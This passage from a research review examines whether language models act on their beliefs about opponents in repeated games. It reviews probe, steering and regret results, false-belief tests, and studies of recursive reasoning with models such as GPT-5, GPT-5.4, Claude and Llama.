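Sobotka and colleagues tested part of this objection by training the same kind of linear formula on the raw record, including the moves, the payoffs and the descriptions of the candidate types. The formula predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe on the activations did. This is unsurprising, because the strategy is just a rate that anyone can estimate by counting moves. The formula did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium, while the probe on the activations did clearly better.

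The result for types arises because a weighted sum of the moves and the candidate rates cannot capture how the two interact. Many A's are evidence for the second type if that type plays A more often than the first, and for the first type otherwise. The probe on the activations also computes a weighted sum, so the model must have already combined the moves and rates for the probe to identify the type. This shows that the model processed the evidence, but not that it used the result to choose a move.

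The researchers used steering to test whether the decoded belief affects the model's move. They scaled up the probe's weights and added them to the model's activations, pushing the decoded belief towards a particular opponent strategy. They checked whether the model's move probabilities came closer to those it had when the opponent really played that strategy. This happened in around 70 per cent of trials in the repeated game, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker it happened only about half the time, and the results for The Chameleon were also at chance.

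The decoded belief therefore has some influence on the move, but not much. The model may make little use of its belief, or the belief guiding the move may be spread across the activations in a way the probe only partly captures, so that steering changes only part of it. Sobotka and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which explanation is right, but argue that in both cases accurate information was available where the model chose its move, and the model did not make full use of it. Probes on each layer support the claim that the information was available, since the opponent's type could still be decoded from the late layers. In Llama, the type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's move became easier to predict soon after, in layers 35 to 40.

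The reply is convincing as evidence that the model had the information to play better, but less convincing as evidence that it understood its opponent. It makes little sense to count information as comprehension if it changes neither the model's answers nor its moves.

A model's written reasoning may influence its moves more than a single direction in its activations does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in which a model navigates grid worlds described in text, with no opponent to identify. When the researchers moved a passage of reasoning from one decision to another, the model's action followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the activations gave only limited control over the action. Changes in the model's stated beliefs also did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

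### How much better the model could have played

Sobotka and colleagues found the best evidence for the belief-action gap without steering the model. They calculated the best response to the belief decoded by the probe, and in about 95 per cent of games it had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. It would have scored about 97.5 if it had acted on its decoded belief. If Llama's chance of making a mistake did not depend on how many points the mistake would lose, a score of 34.4 would mean that it chose the better action about two thirds of the time. The models would also have scored higher if they had played the best responses to the beliefs they stated in words.

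The figure of 95 per cent overstates the gap because it counts any gain, however small. The researchers scored the probability that the model gave to each action, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 99 per cent would still count as losing out. They got the same overall result when they scored only the model's most likely action, so small probabilities given to worse actions do not explain the gap.

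Because the payoffs are random, in about half of these games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent. The total gap therefore includes ordinary mistakes as well as a failure to use beliefs, and separate results for the two kinds of game would show how much each contributes.

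One of Llama's mistakes was to prefer the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B before A in the prompt did not remove the preference, so it came from the letter rather than its position. If A were the best response throughout an experiment, a model with this preference would appear to have understood its opponent from the first round.

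Putting the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the letter bias and changed the model's moves considerably, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. The model's failure to state its belief was therefore not the only problem.

In another test, the models were worst at identifying the opponent's type when the prompt gave only the types' payoffs, yet in that version Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time and Qwen3 86 per cent. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models acted directly on the history and the payoffs without identifying the type. A simpler explanation may be that the actions were tied. In the example prompt, one player's gain is the other's loss and the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, so both actions earn the same on average, about 6.4 points if the opponent is the first type. If the other games were built the same way, every action was a best response,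 and the scores may depend mainly on how the researchers counted ties.

### The same tests on newer models

Sobotka and colleagues could test only stated beliefs and moves for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude reasoned in writing before they answered, which made their beliefs much more accurate in almost every test. They were also better at identifying types with separate rates for red and blue rounds than types with a single rate, as one would expect from a player that can use the stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason in writing, got worse when the extra rates were added, as the open models had. All three models' updates drifted from Bayes' rule, but those of GPT-5 and Claude drifted more slowly.

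GPT-5.4 mini preferred the letter B, while the other two models had mostly lost any such bias. Claude's reasoning included statements about the opponent's strategy. These may have helped reduce its bias, since putting a belief in the prompt had also reduced Llama's.

The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini. In games with two actions, the best response to the model's stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent in games with three actions. The gap between belief and action was therefore small in the simplest games but larger when the model had one more action to choose from.

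### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues describe the gap between knowledge and play using two kinds of theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the sum of r*ₜ − rₜ over T rounds, where r*ₜ is the payoff from the best play in round t and rₜ is the model's own payoff.

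The main example is an opponent that always plays rock. A person who notices this will predict rock and play paper. Several open models predicted the opponent's move almost perfectly but kept playing rock, paper and scissors about equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy and only breaks even.

The table shows results from 100-round games in which the opponent always played the same move. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The learning program in the last row starts with no knowledge of the game.

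| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

High accuracy is less impressive here than it sounds, because language models learn to continue text, and a record in which one player has chosen rock 50 times is easy to continue. Llama 2 without chat training predicted better than the chat version but played worse, which suggests that its predictions came from continuing the pattern and had little to do with choosing a move.

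The researchers also told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24, three times that of the learning program, which had to discover everything for itself. Regret fell to 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximizing reward. When the researchers then removed the history and left only the payoffs and the partner's next move, regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play. With that information, a player only has to find the highest number in a short list. Part of this model's trouble was therefore reading payoffs, a more basic problem than failing to use knowledge of an opponent.

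### Whether the failure persists

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents this criticism, which it calls the "knowing-doing gap", and links it to GPT-4's failure to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes. But not all models have failed against an opponent that always plays rock. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 against opponents that never changed their move, and it consistently made the winning move after about three rounds.

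Riemer and colleagues found the reverse gap in one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Against opponents that repeated one move, its regret was only 0.07, slightly better than the learning program's, yet it predicted their moves correctly only 64 per cent of the time when asked. Testing only its predictions would have underestimated how well it could adapt.

The same model did badly against partners that copied its last move in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.91 per round, close to random play, and it predicted only 39 per cent of the partner's moves, so it failed both to identify the strategy and to respond well to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89 per cent of tit-for-tat's moves but scored 4.8 points a round less than the best play would have. It adapted almost perfectly to a copying partner in the Battle of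 the Sexes.

More recent models have beaten harder opponents than a bot that always plays rock. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 learned to exploit several bots whose moves changed from round to round. No study covered here has repeated the constant-rock test on the strongest models of late 2026, but it would be surprising if they failed. Tests with opponents that react to the model's moves are now more informative. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had more trouble working out an adaptive opponent's beliefs than using those beliefs when the researchers supplied them.

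### Separating belief from choice

In the 2023 study, Fan and colleagues also measured belief and choice separately in a single-round game. One of the opponent's two options paid the opponent more whatever the player did, so the player could predict the opponent's choice from the payoffs and then choose the best reply. The researchers used four sets of payoffs and ran each 20 times per model, swapping the labels of the player's two actions in half the runs.

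| What the model had to do | GPT-3.5: best action | GPT-4: best action |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action directly | 10–50% | 0–10% |
| Predict the opponent, then choose | 25–65% | 60–75% |
| Choose after being told the opponent's action | 80–95% | 100% |

In the middle row, both models predicted the opponent correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 chose the best action only about 70 per cent of the time. It always did so when the researchers gave it the same information.

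Fan and colleagues found two kinds of mistake in the models' explanations. GPT-3.5 mostly ignored its own prediction and chose the action with the higher average payoff. GPT-4 more often changed its prediction while choosing. Its choice may have been sensible given the new prediction, in which case the problem was an unstable belief rather than a failure to act on one.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) raises a similar question about bets. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, which would gain an average of 80 cents per dollar staked. The refusal might show that the model failed to act on its belief, or that it never had a coherent belief. The researchers let a model begin reasoning, split the conversation into separate copies and compared the beliefs that the copies then stated. The beliefs changed meaningfully as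 the model reasoned. To test the belief-action gap fairly, researchers should therefore ask the model for its belief as close as possible to when it commits to its move.

Newer models are better at acting on a belief they are given. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in three one-round games. They told each model how many steps ahead its opponent would reason and checked whether the model's choice was a best response.

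One of the games is the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is the one closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the others choose at random, their average is about 50, so the target is about 33. If they all work this out and choose 33, the target is about 22, and so on. Most of the models could follow this reasoning through many steps. Many of their errors in this game were arithmetical, and accepting answers within 10 per cent of the target instead of 5 often improved the scores substantially.

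The models did less well when the chain had no end. In the money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is 20 again. In equilibrium, players choose at random among several amounts. The models instead kept choosing the same one or few amounts, typically ones that stood out, such as the lowest or highest.

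In these tests, the stronger models of 2025 could usually turn a clear belief into a choice when the game was simple, which weakens the view that language models in general cannot do this. But Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli left out two of the hardest parts of a repeated game, since their models had no history to interpret and no later rounds to consider.

### Forecasting tit-for-tat and still defecting

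An agent can act exactly as its forecast recommends and still do badly. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, describe such a case with an agent called Hypothetical Mind, which ran on GPT-4o. The agent writes down several hypotheses about its opponent's strategy and uses each to predict the next move. A hypothesis gains value when its prediction is right and loses value when it is wrong:

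V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row.

In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 6 points and mutual defection gave each 2. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. Against tit-for-tat, the agent tended to defect, see the opponent defect in return and keep defecting. Within a single round, defecting was the best reply to the move the agent had forecast. But defecting in all ten rounds scores only 28 points against this opponent. The highest possible total is 60, from cooperating for eight rounds and then defecting twice, because the researchers had programmed the opponent to defect in round 10 regardless of the agent's earlier moves.

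The agent correctly forecast the opponent's next move and took that forecast into account, but it did not consider how its own move would change what the opponent did afterwards. Once both sides were defecting, "copies my last move" and "always defects" led to the same forecast, so the agent could keep forecasting correctly without any reason to prefer the first explanation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o earned the most of any version against grim trigger and against other language models prompted to be cooperative or human-like. Explicit forecasting helped more in the Battle of the Sexes.

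Liu and colleagues then added a step in which the agent reviews past rounds and revises its strategy. The new version chose to cooperate, broke out of the cycle and earned more against tit-for-tat than any other version. Their formula for this review measures regret by comparing each move with the best reply to the opponent's move in that round. In the prisoner's dilemma that reply is always to defect, so the formula does not explain the improvement. The return to cooperation more likely came from what GPT-4o wrote when it reviewed the game and proposed new strategies.

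## Strategic play as a test of theory of mind

The GPT-4o agent that kept defecting against tit-for-tat correctly predicted its opponent's next move but ignored how the opponent would react to the agent's own moves. Working out what another player expects, and how those expectations will change, is part of theory of mind. Researchers first tested language models for this ability with short stories, and more recently with repeated games.

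### False-belief stories

In the classic story, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket is distinguishing Sally's outdated belief from the facts. Psychologists usually treat this answer as evidence of theory of mind.

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known tests of this kind. For a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories that remove the false belief. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed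 many of the original stories but got the belief wrong in the changed ones.

More recent models have the same weakness. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite a test that varied who entered, left, spoke and moved objects in its stories. On the hardest stories, accuracy fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had searched for stories that models would get wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to typical accuracy. Adults also sometimes fail on altered stories. According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), studies commonly find that models respond to a character's beliefs to some extent, but less reliably than people do.

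Sahin and her co-authors also studied how models get the right answer, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, with the same heads' outputs from a different story. One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and a group in later layers retrieved the answer. The first group also responded to prompts about a photograph taken before a food truck moved, and to Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values. A signal taken from the photograph prompts changed the model's answers about beliefs as strongly as one taken from the belief stories.

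These results are evidence against simple memorization, since the model uses the same mechanism for stories, photographs and code. They also show that a model can pass a false-belief test by using a general mechanism for tracking outdated information. People seem to be different, because one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The experiment used only three simple story templates, and it may have missed other mechanisms that the models use for beliefs.

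Other evidence shows that models keep a character's belief separate from what the reader knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes linear probes that decoded the two separately from the activations of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

Such stories describe who saw what, so even a perfect score on them would not show that a model can infer a belief from behaviour. In a repeated game, a player sees only moves and payoffs. It has to work out from these what the opponent expects, act on it, and account for the fact that each of its own moves changes those expectations.

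*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) covers part of this gap with tasks in which a model has to act so that someone else forms a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief had to be false as when it had to be true. For example, if it succeeded in 80 per cent of the true-belief tasks, it would succeed in about 40 per cent of the false-belief tasks. People also found those tasks harder.

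### Opponents that model the player

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, built computer opponents that reason about the other player to a chosen depth. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider.

An opponent of order 0 estimates how likely the other player is to choose each place, updates the estimate after every move and plays the best reply. An opponent of order 1 assumes that the other player is of order 0, so it works out what that player has come to expect from it. An opponent of order 2 or higher estimates the probability that the other player is of each lower order, and updates these estimates during the game. Opponents of every order make occasional mistakes, because each chooses the first place with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔV/β)), where ΔV is how much more it expects to earn there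 than at the other and β sets how random its choices are.

The table shows where a hider of each order would hide if it made no mistakes and assumed the seeker was exactly one order below it. An order-0 hider assumes the seeker just repeats its habits. The seeker has mostly looked on the left, while the hider's own habit differs between the two columns.

| Hider | What it assumes about the seeker | Hider has mostly hidden on the right | Hider has mostly hidden on the left |
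|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Repeats its habits | Right | Right |
| Order 1 | Tracks the hider's habits | Left | Right |
| Order 2 | Expects the hider to track the seeker's habits | Left | Left |

With only two places, at least two of the three orders always make the same move, so a seeker needs both kinds of record to tell all three apart.

Devaine and colleagues had 26 people play two 60-round games against each of four opponents: orders 0, 1 and 2, and a random player that favoured one option. In one game, people believed they were playing hide-and-seek against other people, and in the other, they believed they were choosing between two slot machines. The feedback was the same in both. People won about 31 of 60 rounds on average in the social version and 29 in the casino version. Against the random player, their results did not differ between the two versions.

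This is good evidence that these opponents can reveal theory of mind in people, although the effect was small. Thinking about another mind helped only where there was something to gain from it. People's choices also fitted models with recursive beliefs better in the social version. *Reading wild minds*, a 2017 study, tested seven species of primates against opponents of orders 0 and 1 in a game where a fruit was hidden in one of two hands.

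### Language models and people in two games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare 251 people with 2,099 language-model players. The model players were separate runs of four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The researchers ran them between August and October 2025 and published the study in August 2026.

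The first game was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. The published formulas imply that the employee earned 50 points for working when inspected or shirking when not, and nothing otherwise. An employee who tossed a coin would therefore average 25 points per round.

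Some of the models also played with the predict-first prompt that had helped GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. They predicted the employer's choice and then gave the best reply to it. The table shows the average payoffs and the mathematical model that best fitted the choices.

| Player | Payoff, choosing directly | Best fit | Payoff, predicting first | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Fixed rate | 22.4 | Influence play |
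| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning | 27.8 | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | Not tested | |
| People | About 27 | Influence play | Not tested | |

A fixed-rate player works with the same probability in every round. Reinforcement learning tracks only the player's own rewards. Fictitious play estimates the probability P that the employer will not inspect, and changes P after each round by η(x − P), where x is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. Influence play adds a second correction, weighted by κ, for how the player's last move will have changed the employer's expectations. It is therefore the only one of the four that models the employer's beliefs about the player.

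GPT-5's result is more informative than those of the models that predicted first, because nobody told GPT-5 to form a prediction and respond to it. Those models' prompt made them do both, so formulas containing predictions fitted their choices, as expected. Simulated games using GPT-5's fitted formula reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but the simulated player changed its move in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.

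The reinforcement-learning fits mean very little. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds when it chose directly, but in 66 per cent when its choices were simulated with its best-fitting formula. Reinforcement learning fit better than the other three formulas, but all four were poor descriptions of a player that almost never changed its move.

### How Gemini earned more with bad predictions

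Gemini's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it predicted its opponent's move first, although its predictions were right less often than chance. If it always gave the best reply to its prediction, a payoff of 22.4 out of 50 means that it predicted correctly about 45 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 50 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for GPT-4.1, which matches how Sohail and colleagues rank each model's accuracy relative to chance.

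Gemini improved because it had been doing even worse, with a payoff of 14.2 and the right choice in only 28 per cent of rounds. An employee can do this badly only if the employer anticipates its moves. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 almost always shirked when they chose directly, so the employer could inspect them more often. Gemini probably had a similar habit. Having to predict first made its moves vary, which made it harder to exploit.

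Sohail and colleagues found that groups that switched moves more often earned more, with a correlation of 0.74 across the eight groups. They conclude that strategic adaptation was crucial. But any player earning less than 25 could improve by switching at random, without learning anything about the employer. Only payoffs above 25 require moves that fit the employer's behaviour, and even the best players exceeded 25 by less than 3 points.

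Gemini's predictions may have been worse than chance because it expected the employer to repeat recent moves while the employer was adapting to Gemini's. Suppose the employer inspects several times in a row, so Gemini predicts another inspection and works. The employer sees it working and stops inspecting. If Gemini still predicts an inspection, it will be wrong. The published results do not show whether this happened.

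### GPT-5's depth of reasoning

In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs with a reasoning level of 0, 1 or 2. The researchers analysed play with a model called CHASE, in which a level-0 player follows its own habits, a level-1 player tracks its opponent's habits and a level-2 player treats its opponent as level 1. CHASE numbers the same kind of reasoning one level higher than Devaine's scale does. It also estimates, round by round, which level the player thinks it is facing.

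GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against all three levels. Only GPT-5 did better against higher-level opponents, gaining about 0.06 points a round per level, while people lost 0.03 and DeepSeek lost 0.23. Predicting first halved DeepSeek's decline but did not raise its overall score. According to the CHASE estimates, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent at every level, while people did this clearly only against level 0.

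Sohail and colleagues describe this as GPT-5 flexibly adapting its depth of reasoning. But each run of GPT-5 played only 40 rounds against a single opponent, and the researchers then combined three runs into one artificial participant. They therefore showed that GPT-5 played at different depths in different games, but not that it would notice if an opponent changed depth during a game.

The estimated beliefs also depend on how well CHASE describes GPT-5. CHASE gathers evidence over the whole game, but GPT-5's prompt listed only the last ten rounds. People had to rely on memory instead of a list, which may explain part of GPT-5's lead. The comparison of reasoning depths left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which CHASE found no dominant belief. GPT-5 runs with more rounds at the right depth did not score significantly higher, though runs of one model may be too similar to show such a link.

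### Payoff, forecast and belief in hide-and-seek

Sohail and colleagues had to estimate the players' beliefs from their moves. In their hide-and-seek study of October 2026, Xie and colleagues instead asked models about their opponents' beliefs and compared the answers with the truth. The models played against programs of the kind that Devaine and her co-authors designed, so in every round the researchers could read the probability that the program would choose a given place and the probability it assigned to the model choosing that place. They could then score each model separately on its payoff, its forecast of the opponent's move, and its answer about the opponent's belief.

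The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games, using the best reply in each round as the correct answer. Before training, the model played 50-round matches against an order-2 opponent and lost an average of 13.5 points per match as the seeker and 14.4 as the hider. After training, it won an average of 2.3 points as the seeker and lost 1.2 as the hider. A random player scores 0 on average, so the training mostly stopped the model from being exploited, much as predicting first did for Gemini.

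A second version, which also trained the model to name the opponent's strategy and next move, raised payoffs in both roles too. The researchers asked this model for forecasts and beliefs in six recorded games. Its mean squared error was 0.131 for forecasts and 0.016 for beliefs, both larger than the 0.052 and 0.011 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. The model had learned better moves without learning to report what the opponent would do or what it expected.

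A model can choose a good move despite a poor forecast, because forecasts as different as 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move. It can also reason consistently from a wrong forecast. After one run of reinforcement learning, the model's final move followed from its stated forecast more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting 0.5.

Gains from training also carried over poorly to other opponents. After another reinforcement-learning run, the model scored 38.3 as the seeker and 33.4 as the hider against win-stay lose-shift, which reacts only to the last round. It scored about 1 or less in both roles against the order-2 opponent, and lost 8.6 and 17.5 against GPT-5.4. A model that had learned to infer other players' expectations in general should have done better against the last two.

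### GPT-5.4 with true and false beliefs

Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on recorded games of ten rounds. When it had only the history, its reports of the opponent's belief were typically off by about 0.16 (mean squared error 0.027). Always answering 0.5 would have been more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.11 (mean squared error 0.013).

A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to 0.5. If the true belief is 0.6, a report of 0.8 is off by 0.2, while the constant guess is off by 0.1, even though the report is on the correct side of 0.5. GPT-5.4's reports may have contained some information and still been less accurate than the constant guess. But they were too inaccurate to count as reliable tracking of the opponent's belief.

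In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the true belief before each of 54 decisions. It chose the best action in 52 of them (96.3 per cent), compared with 36 (66.7 per cent) when it used its own estimate. Beliefs taken from other games led to worse choices than the true ones, so GPT-5.4 was responding to the belief's content, not just to having a belief in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 could therefore predict an action from a belief but could not reliably infer the belief from earlier actions, and theory of mind requires both. Using a supplied belief is also fairly easy in this game. If a hider expects the seeker to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so a simple rule that picks the opposite side would be enough to predict its choice.

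GPT-5.4's main problem was working out from the history of play what kind of opponent it faced and what that opponent expected. It could carry out the recursive calculation, since its forecasts were almost perfect in 52 of 54 rounds when it received the opponent's exact rules and kept its own running record of the opponent's internal state. The history also contained usable evidence, since a separate predictor trained on many such games forecast much more accurately than GPT-5.4 from the history alone.

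These tests were small, and GPT-5.4's forecasts could not affect the next round. Their results do not contradict those for GPT-5 in rock-paper-scissors, because the models, games and measures all differed.

### Notes about opponents in poker

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, April 2026) looked for theory of mind in what poker-playing models wrote. In each session, three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em. The sessions varied in whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

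Language models then rated the notes from level 0, for notes with nothing about specific opponents, to level 5, for notes on what an opponent thinks about the agent. One agent wrote, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Agents with memory typically reached level 3, which requires predicting, for example, how an opponent will act after checking, and some reached level 5. Poker advice made little difference. Every session without memory scored 0.

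Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for such behaviour to emerge. The comparison cannot show this, because the scores were based on the agents' notes and the agents without memory were not allowed to write any. Those agents could hardly have scored above 0, whatever they had worked out about their opponents. The notes were also less spontaneous than the study suggests, since the agents without poker advice were told to track their opponents.

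A model can also describe an opponent without understanding it. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions against the opponents' actual play, and 55.4 per cent had the direction right, which is no better than guessing. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about opponents who played more unusually. All the agents ran on the same model, so there may have been few real differences between them.

Agents with memory followed a standard chart of opening bets in 67 per cent of decisions, compared with 79 per cent for those without. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from the chart as exploiting particular opponents. But if the agents' descriptions of their opponents were often wrong, acting on them may not have helped. The agents' play seemed to change more after they first described an opponent, though one of the tests for this found no significant effect.

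The study shows that Claude will write detailed hypotheses about other players, including what they think of Claude, and plan bluffs based on those hypotheses. A reactive rule would not explain the content of these notes, but it could still explain Claude's play if the notes had little influence on its betting.

### From good play to theory of mind

The argument that a winning model has theory of mind starts from its earnings, which are higher than a player could achieve without information about the opponent. The model must therefore anticipate the opponent's moves. Those moves depend on what the opponent expects, so the model must also be tracking these expectations. The argument concludes that this is theory of mind, because the model uses another player's expectations to predict that player's behaviour.

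Many results don't support the first step of this argument. We can infer that a player is responding to something that predicts an adaptive opponent's moves only if it earns clearly more than a random player would. Gemini with its predictions and Qwen after training both improved greatly, but they ended up earning about as much as a random player. GPT-5 earned clearly more in rock-paper-scissors.

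A player can anticipate an opponent's moves without tracking what the opponent expects. An order-0 hider hides where the seeker has rarely looked recently, so a seeker can beat it by looking where it has looked least. This rule is reactive because it uses only recent moves. The hider's expectation is just a weighted count of the seeker's moves, so following the rule takes almost the same arithmetic as correctly modeling the hider's belief. Beating an order-0 hider therefore cannot show which of the two the seeker is doing.

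Opponents that reason more deeply about other players are a better test of theory of mind, but they are not a decisive one. Devaine and colleagues simulated opponents of orders 0 to 3, from simplest to most sophisticated, and predicted their choices with a formula that weighs only the two players' past moves. The formula was right 86 per cent of the time for order 0 and 72 per cent for order 3. A player who noticed these regularities could predict most of a sophisticated opponent's moves without modelling its beliefs.

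Comparing models fitted to a player's moves can make a reactive explanation less likely, but only if the comparison includes a good reactive model. In rock-paper-scissors, a model with recursive beliefs fit GPT-5's play clearly better than five alternatives, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play. None of those alternatives resembled the program that Wang and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.1, which predicts an opponent's next move from the opponent's previous two and does not represent beliefs about beliefs. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of model on the same games.

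The last step depends partly on what theory of mind means. Sahin and her co-authors found that models track false beliefs with mechanisms that also handle photographs and code. If theory of mind requires a mechanism used only for minds, success at tracking false beliefs in this way does not demonstrate it. If it means being able to infer beliefs and predict behaviour from them, a general mechanism is enough, provided it keeps working when the situation changes.

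The case for theory of mind is strongest for GPT-5. Without being told to predict its opponents, it did best against those that are hardest to beat with simple habits. A reactive explanation fits the trained Qwen model better, since its moves improved while its belief reports stayed poor. GPT-5.4 falls between the two because it used correct beliefs well but was bad at forming them. Poor belief reports do not rule out theory of mind, however, because a model's activations can contain information that its answers leave out.

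### A false-belief test inside a game

Xie and colleagues suggest games in which the usual cues are the same but a belief-based player and a reactive one would choose differently. One such game could be modelled on the story of Sally and Anne. Suppose a seeker looks on the left in rounds 1 to 4 and on the right in rounds 5 to 10, and a random device hides the object from round 5 on. In one version, the order-0 hider leaves the room before round 5 and returns for round 11. In the other, it stays and watches.

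| What the hider saw | Where it expects the seeker to look in round 11 | Where it hides | Where the seeker should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–4 | Left | Right | Right |
| Rounds 1–10 | Right | Left | Left |

The record of moves and payoffs is identical in the two versions, so a reactive rule gives the same answer in both, while a model that tracks the hider's belief should give opposite answers. To check that the model has not just learned to ignore the rounds the hider missed, experimenters could also give the hider a false report of the seeker's moves, or reveal the moves only after a delay. No study covered here has run this test on a language model.

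It would also be useful to test models on the slot-machine version of hide-and-seek. If a model plays equally well whether the prompt describes another player or a machine, it probably doesn't benefit from thinking about the opponent as another mind. If, like people, it plays better when the prompt describes another player, the reactive explanation is less plausible, unless the wording just makes the model vary its moves more. The random opponent that favours one option would again be the control.

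Experimenters could also test whether the same model can both infer an opponent's strategy and use that knowledge. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) has a suitable design. One version of its prompt describes how deeply the opponent reasons, while the other omits this and lets the model look up the opponent's past moves. A model that plays well only with the description can reason about a known opponent but cannot work out which opponent it faces.
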